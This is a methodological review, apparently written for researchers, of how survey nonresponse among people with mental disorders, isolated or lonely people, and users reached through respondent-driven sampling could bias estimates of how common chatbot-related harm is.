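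| Personality disorders | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Eating disorders | 51.5% | 29.6% |
| Substance use disorders | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Psychotic disorders | 15.2% | 17.9% |

Some rows in the table are based on few people. For example, only 56 of the invited Norwegians had a specialist diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and 10 of them took part. Still, apart from eating disorders, people with a given diagnosis took part at roughly similar rates in the two studies. Participation differed much more among people without a psychiatric history, at 44% in the study with a health examination and 25% in the one with a psychiatric interview. The similar rates among people with a diagnosis may be partly a coincidence, since everyone invited in Norway had already taken part in HUNT4. But they raise the possibility that patients are overrepresented in a study about mental illness mainly because healthy people are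 put off by it.

### Why the results differ

Knudsen and colleagues suggest that people with experience of mental illness care more about research on it, and that some may have welcomed the chance to talk. In the gambling experiment described earlier, an invitation that mentioned gambling also drew a sample with more gamblers. But the topic cannot be the whole explanation, because PART was also about mental health and people with a psychiatric diagnosis still answered less often.

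*Clinical Characteristics, Life Adversities and Personality Traits in Monozygotic Twins* reports on recruitment for a Danish study of depression and bipolar disorder in identical twins. It found that 58% of participants and 50% of non-participants had a diagnosis, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the non-participants, 62.5% of those who never responded had a diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who replied and declined. Interest in the topic can affect only people who read the invitation, and the least well may not read it.

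Another likely reason is that the Norwegians had already volunteered once. People with mental health problems were less likely to join HUNT4, so those who did may have been unusually able or willing to take part in research. PART's questionnaire provides a small test of this idea. Forsell and colleagues sent it to 133 people six years after their first psychotic episode, and 57% returned it, slightly more than in the general population. But these 133 had stayed in a treatment study for all six years. Of the 175 people who started the study, 43% returned the questionnaire.

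The two rounds of selection in Trøndelag may partly have cancelled each other out. Depending on age and sex, anxiety and depression were up to 20% more common in the county than among HUNT4 participants, so HUNT4 may have included as few as 83% of the people with these conditions that a representative sample would have. The interview study then over-represented people with depression by about 22%, since they made up 5.9% of those invited but 7.2% of those who took part. Using the 83% figure, the combined effect is 0.83 × 1.22 = 1.01, which is almost exactly the right share.

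People with addictions were underrepresented in both rounds. Diagnosed alcohol abuse was twice as common in the county as in HUNT4, and the interview study retained only about 66% of the expected share of people with substance use disorders. If the two groups are comparable, the final sample had about a third as many people with addictions as it should have (0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33).

People who seek help may also differ from equally distressed people who don't. Knudsen and colleagues could check this without relying on medical records because everyone invited had been given the chance to answer questions about distress in HUNT4. Of those who scored above the cut-off for significant distress, 26.8% took part in the interview study, compared with 25.7% of those below it. Distress alone therefore made almost no difference to participation, while having been in outpatient care made more. Knudsen and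 colleagues suggest that people who contact a doctor when they feel unwell may also be more likely to follow through on other things, including invitations. Only 9.6% of the 406 people who answered too few of the distress questions took part, and their level of distress is unknown.

Some people talk to a chatbot instead of seeing a professional. If untreated people in distress are less willing than patients to take part in surveys, a survey could include many people with a psychiatric history and still have too few who rely on a chatbot alone.

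It is harder to test whether people answer less often while they are acutely ill. Of the people who spent time in a psychiatric hospital within a month of the invitation, 5 of 29 (17%) took part. The rate was 22% for hospital stays between a month and a year away from the invitation and 29% for those more than a year away. This fits the idea that acute illness keeps people from answering, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Among outpatients, about 30% took part regardless of when they received care.

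Knudsen and colleagues counted care received after the invitation as well as before it, so the interview itself could have led some participants to seek help. This probably explains little of the result, because the difference was about as large for outpatient care received more than a year before or after the invitation.

### Who drops out later

Most people with a mental disorder who join a long study seem about as likely to stay in it as everyone else. *Mental disorders, attrition at follow-up, and questionnaire non-completion in epidemiologic research* (Dupuis, Strippoli and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,728 residents of Lausanne who had given a psychiatric interview. About five and a half years later, 23.5% did not take part in a second interview. Depression, bipolar disorder, psychosis and substance use disorders at the first interview did not significantly predict who would be missing.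 People who had ever had an anxiety disorder were slightly more likely to return, with about 21% missing, compared with 25% of people who had never had one.

The result was different for questionnaires. Dupuis and colleagues also gave every participant about 30 pages of questions to answer and mail back, and 27.5% never returned them. After adjustment, the odds of not returning them were 24% higher for people who had ever had major depression. A researcher had phoned participants to arrange each interview and offered to come to their homes, but participants had to complete the questionnaire unprompted. A chatbot study that relies on weekly online surveys is more like the questionnaire than the interview.

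Both effects are weak. Dupuis and colleagues tested six groups of disorders against two outcomes, and the anxiety result barely reached statistical significance. Only 23 people had a psychotic disorder, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The study also used lifetime diagnoses up to the first interview, so someone who became severely depressed in year five and then ignored the second invitation would look like an ordinary dropout.

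In Stockholm, people with a psychiatric history were less likely to stay in the PART study. *Does depressed persons with non-cardiovascular morbidity have a higher risk of CVD*, which uses the study's data, reports that 83% of first-wave participants took part again about three years later, and that those who dropped out were much like those who had originally refused.

### People whom surveys never invite

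Register linkage can describe people who refused a survey invitation, but not people who never received one. *A review of excluded groups and non-response in population-based mental health surveys* (Wright, Pagliaro and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 national surveys from 14 high-income countries. Fourteen left out homeless people, hospital patients and people in prison, 12 left out people in residential care, and 11 left out people who did not speak the local language. These groups were often left out because the researchers sampled only private homes.

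Four of the surveys estimated that the groups they excluded made up between 1% and 3.5% of the population. But severe mental illness is much more common in these groups. British surveys in the 1990s found psychotic disorders in 8% of people living in homeless hostels, compared with 1% of the general population, and in 7% to 14% of prisoners, compared with 0.4%.

Suppose a survey leaves out 2% of adults, that 8% of them have a psychotic disorder, and that 0.5% of everyone else does. The true prevalence would be 0.65%, but the survey would find 0.5%, missing about a quarter of people with psychosis. For chatbot research, leaving out hospital patients and people in hostels probably matters more than leaving out prisoners, because most prisoners have little or no access to the internet.

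Some survey teams went back to people who had refused, with contradictory results. In Australia, only about 40% of the refusers contacted agreed to answer a short questionnaire. Those who agreed were more distressed than the original respondents in Perth but less distressed in Sydney, and including them would have raised the national distress score only from 14.4 to 14.8. In the Netherlands, refusers were 1.75 times as likely as respondents to have had recent mood or anxiety problems, but in an earlier round of the same survey, refusers had slightly better mental health than respondents. Most refusers said no again, so the results from both countries cover only those who changed their minds.

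Japanese researchers compared 129 areas with survey response rates from 5% to 80% and found no relationship between an area's response rate and how common mental disorders appeared to be there. When they surveyed one area twice, they found fewer disorders in the round with the higher response rate. One possible explanation is that people with disorders were more willing to answer than others, but the two rounds also took place in different years.

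### What carries over to chatbot studies

The finding most likely to hold for chatbot surveys is that people with psychosis or addiction take part less. They took part less in the Danish studies, and they were no more likely than others to take part in the Norwegian interview study, even though its topic was mental health and everyone invited had volunteered before. People with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder took part more in some studies and less in others. A survey presented as research on chatbots and mental health will probably attract people who have been in treatment, as the Connect survey described earlier seems to have done.

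This uncertainty matters because researchers could underestimate or overestimate the same harm depending on how they recruited. Suppose everyone harmed by a chatbot has a psychotic disorder, and that harmed patients answer as often as other patients with the same diagnosis. By the formula for prevalence, a survey would then find 36% of the true prevalence of harm with the Danish participation rates (15.2 / 42.7) and 70% with the Norwegian ones (17.9 / 25.4). If everyone harmed has bipolar disorder instead, the survey would find 78% of the true prevalence with the Danish rates and 151% with the Norwegian ones.

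These percentages do not apply directly to opt-in panels. The Nordic researchers wrote to named people, most of whom had not asked to take part in research, while Prolific members choose which paid tasks to do. The Norwegian interview study is a closer comparison because it drew on people who had already volunteered, and the high rate of depression among MTurk workers is consistent with its findings. But a panel member who is too ill to log in for a month never sees the study and is not recorded as refusing it. The Nordic samples were also older than most groups of chatbot users. In Næstved, researchers invited everyone over 30 but only a quarter of people in their twenties.

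A Danish or Norwegian team could apply the same method to a chatbot survey by drawing 50,000 adults from the population register, asking them about chatbot use and harm, and linking all of them to psychiatric records, whether or not they responded. This would show whether people with psychosis or bipolar disorder responded less often, but not how many of the nonrespondents used chatbots, because health registers don't routinely record chatbot use.

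People also appear in registers only after a diagnosis, so registers could not have identified in advance the people whose first psychotic episodes made up most of the Vanderbilt cases. The 15% participation rate for psychotic disorders comes from people whom psychiatrists had already diagnosed, often years earlier. Someone in the first weeks of an episode may be less likely to answer a survey than these people, or much more likely if they are convinced that they have made a great discovery with a chatbot's help.

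## Whether isolated people answer surveys less often

There is less direct evidence on whether isolated people skip surveys than on whether people with psychiatric diagnoses do, and there is even less on loneliness. Nordic registers record treatment for depression but not whether someone has friends or feels lonely, so researchers mostly have to study people who answered one survey and ignored a later one. This is a serious gap for chatbot research, because people with few others to talk to may rely on chatbots most.

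### Few contacts, loneliness and concealment

Having few contacts, feeling lonely and telling nobody about one's distress are different things. A researcher can count a person's contacts, but only that person knows whether they feel lonely. Someone with many friends can still hide suicidal thoughts from all of them.

Løvsletten and Brenn (2024), in *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, compared contacts and loneliness in 17,796 adults who took part in a health survey in Tromsø, Norway, in 1994–95. They classed people as "most isolated" if at most one of these was true: they lived with a partner, went to organized gatherings at least monthly, or had supportive friends. In this group, 8.8% of women had felt lonely "a lot" or "very much" in the past two weeks, compared with 1.0% of the least isolated women. Most of the isolated women were therefore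 not lonely, and by the study's figures, about three-fifths of the lonely women were outside the most isolated group.

The share of people counted as lonely also depends on the questions used. Fewer than 3% of the Tromsø participants counted as lonely. In *The Impact of Digital Mental Health Services on Loneliness and Mental Health*, Magid, Sagui-Henson and colleagues (2023) found that 57.8% of 919 new users of an online mental health service did. People seeking help are probably lonelier than average, but the questions differed too. Tromsø participants were asked outright whether they had felt lonely, which some may be ashamed to admit, while Magid and colleagues used a scale of three indirect questions.

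### Why isolated people might not answer

The social-integration theory of nonresponse, which Groves and Couper helped develop, holds that people with many social ties are more likely to take part in surveys. *Enhancing the Understanding of the Relationship Between Social Integration and Nonresponse* (Amaya, 2015) gives several reasons. People tend to act as they think other members of their groups would. They may feel guilty about turning an interviewer away, or worry that a neighbour will disapprove. They are also more likely to expect the results to help a group they belong to, for example through safer streets or better-funded schools. People without such ties have less reason to take part.

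One objection is that most social groups have no expectations about surveys. Some researchers therefore prefer a narrower theory that people who volunteer or take part in public life answer surveys out of a sense of civic duty. The two theories make different predictions about chatbot users. Under the narrower one, a man who votes in every election but eats alone every night will probably answer, while a woman with a large family and no interest in public affairs may not.

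Researchers also have to reach people before they can persuade them to take part. Groves and Couper analysed contact and cooperation separately. As *Explaining the Size and Nature of Response in a Survey* summarizes their work, contact depends mainly on physical barriers to reaching people, when they are at home, how the interview takes place and when interviewers call. An isolated person who rarely goes out might be easy to reach but likely to refuse. Calling at more hours of the day would help reach more people but do little to persuade those who refuse.

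### The American time-use studies

In the American Time Use Survey, people report how they spent the previous day. Its sample comes from households that have already completed the Current Population Survey, a government survey about work, so researchers know a lot about the people who don't answer the second survey.

Abraham, Maitland and Bianchi (2006), listed in the *Summary of ATUS Nonresponse Bias Studies*, tested whether people didn't answer the American Time Use Survey because they were too busy or because they had weak ties to their communities. They found little support for busyness but considerable support for weak community ties, mainly because people with weak ties were harder to reach. In another study in the summary, however, 16% of nonrespondents said they were too busy. About 60% of the nonresponse came from failure to make contact and about 40% from refusals. Adjusting for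 nonrespondents changed the estimates of time use only modestly.

Amaya measured social ties more directly, using earlier survey answers from 4,820 people in the time-use sample. The questions covered voting, contacting officials, belonging to community groups, family dinners, favours for neighbours and similar activities. A statistical model sorted 39% of these people into an "integrated" group and 61% into an "isolated" one. The "isolated" label is misleading because it covers most of the sample and because the groups differed most in civic and political activity.

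After adjustment for demographic characteristics, the odds of answering were about 46% higher in the integrated group than in the isolated group. (Amaya describes the model's coefficient, 0.379, as a change in probability, but in a logistic model it is a change in the log odds.) With an overall response rate of about 56%, this corresponds to response rates of roughly 61% among integrated people and 52% among isolated people. If a chatbot harmed only isolated people, and those harmed answered as often as other isolated people, the prevalence measured by a survey with these response rates would be about 93% of the true prevalence.

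Compared with integrated people, isolated people had 27% higher odds of refusing rather than answering, and 47% higher odds of being unreachable despite repeated attempts. Interviewers never tried to contact some people, mostly because they had moved, and the odds of being in this group were about twice as high for isolated people. An email invitation might still reach someone who has moved, so an online survey could lose fewer isolated people this way.

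In the American data, people who were active in civic life answered more often, but close ties with family or neighbours made no significant difference. In a European survey of people aged 50 and over, however, Amaya found that contact with children and grandchildren predicted response more strongly than civic activity did. The models explained no more than 5% of the variation in who answered either survey, so social integration is a weak predictor of whether a particular person will respond.

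The most isolated people may have been missing from these comparisons altogether. About a quarter of the people asked did not answer the survey that supplied the American data on social ties, and 38% did not answer the first round of the European survey.

Even a weak relationship can distort an estimate when the survey asks about the activity that makes people likely to respond. *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* (Abraham, Helms and Presser, 2009) compared how much volunteering people had reported in the Current Population Survey with whether they later answered the time-use survey. Those who answered had volunteered much more than those who did not, so an estimate based on respondents alone would exaggerate how many Americans volunteer. The difference also appeared within demographic groups, so ordinary demographic weights can't remove it. Amaya found significant bias in nearly all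 of 40 measures of social activities and roles in the two surveys, which overall made people look more socially active than they were.

An unpaid survey about chatbot harm could be biased if people who give their time to strangers use chatbots differently from people who don't. The bias may be weaker on crowdwork platforms, where members are paid to answer and don't feel pressure to please an interviewer.

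### Contact with friends and relatives

The clearest evidence that people with few personal contacts drop out comes from Tokyo. In *Factors associated with follow-up difficulty in longitudinal studies involving community-dwelling older adults*, Kawai, Ejiri and colleagues (2020) followed people aged 65 to 85 who had answered a postal questionnaire in 2012. They counted people as isolated if they were in touch with friends and relatives outside their household less than once a week. Two years later, they sent a second questionnaire. They sent progressively shorter versions to people who didn't reply, and finally visited the remaining non-responders at home.

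| How people finally answered | People analysed | Isolated in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Second questionnaire | 2,000 | 23.5% |
| Shortened questionnaire (10 questions) | 369 | 24.9% |
| Postcard (5 questions) | 193 | 30.6% |
| Home visit | 63 | 30.2% |
| Never answered | 68 | 39.7% |

People who never answered had 1.79 times the odds of having been isolated compared with people who returned the second questionnaire, after adjustment for age, sex, health, finances and ability to manage daily tasks (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.06). The true difference could therefore be large or almost nothing. Kawai and colleagues excluded people who refused the home visit in advance from the "never answered" group, so the group is not typical of all refusers.

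Losing these people would have barely changed the estimate of isolation. Across all 2,693 people in the table, 24.8% were isolated, 1.3 percentage points more than among those who returned the second questionnaire. About 47% of the 7,015 residents in the study areas did not answer the 2012 survey, and Kawai and colleagues could not make the same comparison for that survey. A survey of chatbot users would include many younger people, whose reasons for ignoring a questionnaire may have less to do with failing health.

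Other studies have found no difference or the opposite pattern. Wright and colleagues report that in NEMESIS-2, a Dutch mental health survey of 6,646 people aged 18 to 64, nonresponders were less likely to live alone. People living alone also made up a larger share of the sample than of the population. The sampling method could explain this larger share. If interviewers choose one adult per household, someone who lives alone is certain to be chosen, while someone who lives with three other adults has a one-in-four chance. But this would not explain why nonresponders were less likely to live alone.

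Elsewhere, single people seem to be underrepresented. In the same review, respondents to a Japanese survey were more likely to be married than the general population, and an Irish survey had too few young single adults. These results are weak evidence about isolation, since a student who lives alone may see friends every day.

Amaya's review of earlier research describes a Dutch survey in which people who took part in more cultural activities were harder to reach and more likely to refuse at first. In an American survey, people who agreed immediately and people who initially refused differed only slightly in how often they saw friends, relatives and neighbours, and in no consistent direction. Both studies used people who eventually answered as stand-ins for people who never did, but the Tokyo results suggest that the two groups may differ.

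### Loneliness

Magid and colleagues could test whether lonely people drop out of a study, but not whether they join. They invited 8,786 people who had recently started using an employer-paid mental health service, and 950 agreed to take part. Of the 919 who answered every loneliness question, 690 gave complete answers again three months later. These 690 had been no more or less lonely at the start than the other 229, but they had been more depressed, anxious and stressed. People in better mental health were therefore more likely to drop out.

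The paper's 97% response rate is the share of the 950 volunteers who completed the loneliness questions. Counting everyone invited, the rate was 10.5%. Nobody knows how lonely the other 7,836 people were. If half of them were lonely, lonely people would have been more likely than others to join, but if 70% were, lonely people would have been less likely to join. The finding about dropout would be the same either way.

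Løvsletten and Brenn write that the loneliest and most isolated people in Tromsø were "probably less likely to attend" the health surveys. Their only evidence is that unmarried people attended a later survey less often. Marital status is a poor measure of loneliness, and they point out that people in a bad marriage can feel lonely.

Their figures suggest that isolated people answered the follow-up survey seven years later slightly less often than others, while lonely people answered about as often. The most isolated group made up 15.4% of the original sample and 13.3% of those with answers from both surveys. Lonely people made up 2.5% of the original sample and 2.6% of those who answered the loneliness question both times. The comparison is rough because the 2.6% represents only 112 lonely people and the researchers did not invite everyone to the follow-up survey. Deaths, moves and skipped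 questions could also have affected the result.

In both studies, researchers measured loneliness only among people who had already agreed to take part once, so a lonely person who ignores every invitation would not appear in either.

### Distress hidden from friends and family

Even a survey that reached every isolated person could miss people who have close relationships but hide their distress. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she had told them she was depressed. But neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. She had confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist, in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her family found out months after her death, when her best friend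 asked to look at her laptop.

A questionnaire that counted close contacts would probably have classed Rottenberg as well connected, so the social-integration theory does not predict that she would refuse a survey. Nobody can know whether she would have disclosed her suicidal thoughts in one. If she had taken part and concealed them, the result would have been a measurement error, and giving more weight to isolated respondents would not have corrected it. Her therapist's notes could not have recorded these thoughts either, because the therapist did not know about them.

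A single case cannot show how common such concealment is. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to others because they think they are a burden. Researchers could estimate how many chatbot users hide their distress by asking everyone who reports suicidal thoughts whom they have told. The answer options should list "a chatbot" separately from friends, relatives and professionals. An anonymous online form might get more honest answers than an interview, especially from people who have not told anyone they know.

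## Recruiting hidden users through people they know

Someone who ignores a survey invitation from a stranger might accept one from a friend. In respondent-driven sampling, participants recruit people they know from the group being studied, and researchers weight the answers by how many members of that group each participant knows. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced the method for "hidden" populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members could face trouble if others knew they belonged. HIV researchers have used it widely to study people who inject drugs, sex workers and men who have sex with men.

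People who rely on a chatbot for company, or who talk to one about suicide, are similarly hidden. Outside researchers have no list of these users, many of whom may be too embarrassed to tell a stranger about their use.

### Seeds, coupons and waves

*Comparison of Respondent Driven Sampling Estimators to Determine HIV Prevalence* (Wirtz, Mehta and colleagues, 2016) describes how an HIV study in Moscow recruited men who have sex with men. The researchers started with 14 "seeds", chosen because they knew many other such men. They gave each seed four coupons to pass on to men he knew, and gave three coupons to every eligible man who came in with one. The seeds' recruits formed the first wave, the men those recruits brought in formed the second, and so on. The study reached 31 waves and 1,376 men in two and a half years.

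Participants usually earn one payment for taking part and another for each person they recruit. The second payment gives them a reason to persuade friends who would ignore a researcher. The limit on coupons stops a popular participant from filling the sample with friends and pushes recruitment further from the seeds. After enough waves, the mix of participants should no longer depend on who the seeds were. In practice, a few seeds often lead to most of the recruits. In Moscow, one seed's chain supplied 74% of the sample.

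The researchers also ask for each participant's network degree, which is the number of people in the target population they know who could recruit them. The Moscow team asked each participant how many men who have sex with men he knew in the region, and how many of those he had seen in the past six months.

### Weighting people by their contacts

A user known by 20 other users is more likely to receive a coupon than one known by only two. In *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, Volz and Heckathorn calculate how much more likely by treating recruitment as a random walk, in which each participant passes a coupon to one randomly chosen contact.

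After enough steps, the chance that a given person holds the coupon is proportional to their degree, the number of contacts they have. To see why, suppose this is already true. A person with d contacts holds the coupon with probability proportional to d and passes it to each contact with probability 1/d, so every link in the network is equally likely to carry it. Someone with twice as many links is therefore twice as likely to receive the coupon, and the proportions stay the same at the next step.

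Volz and Heckathorn correct for this by dividing each answer by the participant's degree:

estimated prevalence = sum of (y / d) / sum of (1 / d)

Here y is 1 for a harmed participant and 0 for anyone else. The table applies the formula to five invented chatbot users.

| Degree (d) | Harmed | Weight (1/d) | Weight of harmed users (y/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | 0.25 | 0 |
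| 10 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | No | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The raw rate of harm is 40% and the weighted rate is 60%. The weighted rate is higher because one of the harmed users has only two contacts and so represents many similar people whom the coupons did not reach.

That user also has half of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on how many contacts they reported. If they had reported one contact instead of two, the estimate would have been 73%. If they had reported four, it would have been 47%. An error in a large contact count matters much less. If the user with 20 contacts had reported 40, the estimate would have risen only to 62%.

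People give rough estimates of how many contacts they have. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) compiled the number of contacts (degree) that participants reported in 53 samples from 12 countries. The distributions were extremely skewed. In a Montreal sample of men who have sex with men, the median was 30 contacts but the mean was 169, because a few men reported very large numbers. Across the samples, 82% of the reported numbers above 15 were multiples of ten, and another 12% were other multiples of five.

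Avery and colleagues call these reports imprecise but not necessarily inaccurate, and think some people may really know more than 1,000 others in the group. Rounding 43 contacts to 40 barely changes an estimate. The smallest answers affect it most, because someone who reports one contact gets as much weight as 30 people who each report 30 combined. Some participants reported zero contacts, and Avery and colleagues changed those answers to one because somebody must have recruited these people. In a prevalence estimate, that change would give the largest possible weight to participants whose answers were certainly wrong.

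### What has to be true for the weights to work

Volz and Heckathorn's proof depends on several assumptions:

- Participants report their degree accurately.
- They choose at random among their contacts.
- Relationships are mutual, so that if one person could recruit another, the reverse is also true.
- The network is connected, so that a chain starting anywhere could eventually reach anyone.
- People can take part more than once, or the sample is so small compared with the population that it makes no difference.

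Wirtz and colleagues write that real studies often break these rules. Most let each person take part only once. Nobody knows how accurately people report their degree. Participants who earn money for each recruit may also choose friends who seem likely to turn up.

Volz and Heckathorn answer that non-random recruitment choices cause no bias unless they are related to the outcome or to degree. That defence is reasonable for a study of, say, musicians' incomes, but weaker for chatbot harm, because a participant may think first of a friend who had a frightening experience with a chatbot, or may decide not to bother that friend.

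### A test against a known population

Researchers can rarely check the accuracy of respondent-driven sampling, because they use it on populations that nobody has counted. McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, tested it in 25 Ugandan villages where a long-running health study already had records on all 2,402 male heads of household. They started with ten initial participants, paid participants in soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar, and recruited 927 men within eight weeks.

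The sample matched the population in most respects, but it had too few young and wealthy men. Men under 30 were 22% of the population and 14% of the sample. The wealthiest group was 26% of the population and 18% of the sample.

Weighting by degree did not help. Only 31% to 37% of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the raw percentages, depending on the formula and the sample size. The typical error rose slightly, from 6 to 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50% to 74% of the time.

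The weights failed because the missing men did not have markedly fewer contacts than the others. Interviews suggested instead that men were missing because older men did not consider unmarried young men heads of household and so did not offer them coupons, and because a bar of soap was a weaker incentive for wealthy men. McCreesh and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the method as a form of convenience sampling, though possibly a better one than most. They add that their test may have been a best case, since heads of household have no reason to hide.

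A follow-up on the same villages, *Respondent Driven Sampling* (McCreesh, Copas and colleagues, 2013), separates men who never received an offer from men who received one and did not come. Recruiters reported offering coupons to 18% of men in their twenties and 33% of men aged 50 or over, but men of all ages were about equally likely to come once they had an offer. Some of the shortfall among wealthier men arose after the offer, as 69% of the wealthiest men who received one took part, compared with 85% of the poorest.

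In the follow-up, 53% of the men who had taken part in the latest round of the health study joined the new sample, compared with 21% of those who had not. Friends offered coupons less often to the men who had missed the health study, and those men were less likely to come when they got one. Some of them may have been away from the villages, but recruitment through friends still seems to have reproduced much of the nonresponse that researchers hope it will avoid.

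As a partial remedy, McCreesh and colleagues asked recruiters collecting their second payment whom they had offered coupons to, and gave more weight to the kinds of men who had tended not to come. This reduced the error in the estimates of wealth by 38% but barely changed the estimates of age, because most young men had not received offers. A chatbot study could use the same correction for things a friend can see, such as age and sex, but not for suicidal thoughts the friend doesn't know about.

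### How much the answer varies between samples

Even when every assumption holds, one sample can give a very different answer from the next. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on 85 real networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One consisted of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug injectors and their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. The researchers drew 10,000 simulated samples of 500 people from each network, assuming that everyone recruited at random, everyone invited took part, and everyone reported their degree correctly.

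The estimates were right on average, but they varied widely from sample to sample. Goel and Salganik measured this variation with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. The median design effect was 11 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools. A sample of 500 was therefore only about as informative as a random sample of 45 people in Colorado Springs and 85 in the schools. The usual confidence intervals did not reflect this. In Colorado Springs, a typical 95% interval contained the true value in only 52% of samples.

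Friends tend to be alike, so a referral chain that enters a tight group of similar people can stay there for several waves of recruitment. Each new participant then adds little information.

If 5% of AI companion users have been harmed, researchers would need a simple random sample of about 460 people to estimate that share with a margin of error of two percentage points. Given the design effects above, they would need between 2,700 and 5,000 people with respondent-driven sampling.

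Goel and Salganik also found that weighting usually made little difference, because most of the traits they examined were almost unrelated to how many contacts a person had. Weighting helped most with sex work, drug dealing and unemployment, which were more closely related to the number of contacts. It could well help with estimates of chatbot harm too, if people who know few other users are at higher risk.

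A field study in Winnipeg, Canada, suggests that the choice of seeds can affect the results long after recruitment begins. Wylie and Jolly (2013), in *Understanding recruitment*, ran two recruitment efforts at once among people at risk of HIV. One began with 22 people staff had chosen, and the other with 118 people who had heard about the study and asked to join. Street-involved youth made up 18% of the recruits in the first group and 7% in the second, while sex workers made up 7% and 14%. Some of the weighted estimates differed so much that their confidence intervals did not overlap. The two efforts should have produced similar estimates if the influence of the seeds had worn off.

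### Marijuana users who did not recruit one another

Respondent-driven sampling also needs participants who will pass on the coupons. Hathaway, Hyshka and colleagues (2010), in *Whither RDS?*, tried to recruit 40 regular marijuana users in each of four Canadian cities. They wanted people who were working or studying and had stable housing, whom drug research usually misses. Their seeds said they knew other users. But after several months, three cities had fewer than ten participants each, and Toronto had 18.

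Hathaway and colleagues reached their recruitment targets only by adding seeds, dropping the limit of three referrals and advertising with posters and a website. In Halifax, just 7 of the final 49 participants, who included some tobacco users, had been referred by another participant. Even in Toronto and Montreal, few chains produced more than one further referral. The researchers could not use the weights because there were so many seeds and the chains were so short.

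The design may have been partly to blame. Participants received $20 for their own interview, which lasted over an hour, but for each referral they got only an entry in a draw for a $500 gift certificate. A guaranteed payment might have worked better. Participants told the researchers that recruiting was more work, or imposed more on their friends, than they had expected.

Most chatbot users are probably more like these marijuana users than like people who inject drugs, who often have to deal with other users to get supplies. People can use ChatGPT without knowing anyone else who does, and two colleagues who both use it at work may never have discussed it.

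### Online communities of chatbot users

No published study appears to have used respondent-driven sampling to recruit chatbot users. The closest are small interview studies that used snowball sampling, in which participants refer other people but researchers do not weight the answers by how many other users each participant knows. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) draws on interviews with 26 people who had asked AI for advice about communicating with others. The researchers found them through social media posts and referrals. For *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), researchers sent private messages to people on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu whose profiles or posts mentioned an AI partner. Some were suspicious of the researchers' motives, and an invitation from a friend might have reassured them.

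People with AI companions are the most promising group for the method, because many of them talk to one another online. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited from eight Reddit forums, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ChatbotRefugees. Most of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) came from Discord or Reddit. Samples like these have too many people who enjoy discussing their experiences. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), another interview study that recruited on Reddit, acknowledges that its participants were unusually reflective and articulate. Forum members could use coupons to invite people they know who use a companion but would never post about it.

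*Implementation of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Bertoni, Szklo and Bastos, 2026) shows that the whole process can run online. The researchers recruited e-cigarette users in Rio de Janeiro, where selling the devices is illegal. Each participant who finished the questionnaire received three single-use codes to send to friends by WhatsApp, email or social media. Twelve seeds led to a sample of 330 people in about nine months, with chains of up to 21 waves. Recruitment was slow until the researchers raised the payment from about $2 to about $4.

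Payment also attracts ineligible people. Goel and Salganik (2009) note that people who don't use drugs commonly try to join studies of drug injectors for the money. In Rio, Bertoni and colleagues rejected 156 of 508 attempts to enter because the person was ineligible or had already taken part. They blocked repeated codes, email addresses and dates of birth, then looked for near-duplicates by hand. A chatbot study would need at least these checks, and could also ask for a screenshot of the person's account. Truong, Grasso and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing Theory and Practice in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, tried replacing the small cash payments for recruiting with raffle entries. This might reduce the temptation to cheat, but the marijuana study suggests it could also weaken the incentive to recruit.

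Degree is harder to define online than in a village. A member of a Discord server may have read posts by thousands of people, none of whom know them, so the relationship is not mutual. It would be better to ask participants how many AI companion users they have exchanged private messages with in the past month.

Online groups may also differ sharply from one another. If people who love their AI companions rarely talk to people who have given theirs up, recruitment chains will tend to stay within one group, and the estimate will depend on which group the seeds came from. Researchers could start with seeds in several communities and count how often recruitment crosses between them. If it almost never does, they should not combine the results into one estimate.

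### Users who know no other user

No participant can give a coupon to a person who knows nobody else in the target population (a degree of zero), so that person's response propensity is zero. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge this for e-cigarette users who have no contact with others.

Suppose 30% of people with AI companions know no other companion user, and 10% of these isolated users have been harmed, compared with 2% of the rest. The true prevalence of harm is 4.4% (0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2%). A respondent-driven sample of any size will give an estimate of about 2%, even if every assumption of the method holds for the users who do know others.

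Weighting cannot fix this, because the sample contains nobody with zero contacts to weight. The formula's weight, 1/d, is also undefined when d is zero. Researchers could assume that people with no contacts are like those with one or two, but they could not check that assumption from the sample.

Using isolated users as seeds doesn't solve the problem either, because they have nobody to recruit. Researchers also choose seeds by hand, so each seed's chance of selection is unknown, and Volz and Heckathorn advise leaving seeds out of the estimate.

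Volz and Heckathorn recognize that the method describes only the largest connected part of a network, but they consider this a minor limitation in most studies. They point out that this part includes 99% of people in a purely random network whose members have five links on average. By the same mathematics, the share falls to 80% with an average of two links and 58% with an average of 1.5. With an average of one link or fewer, there is no large connected part, and every chain soon dies out. Goel and Salganik did not test this problem in their simulations, because they removed everyone outside the largest connected part before drawing samples.

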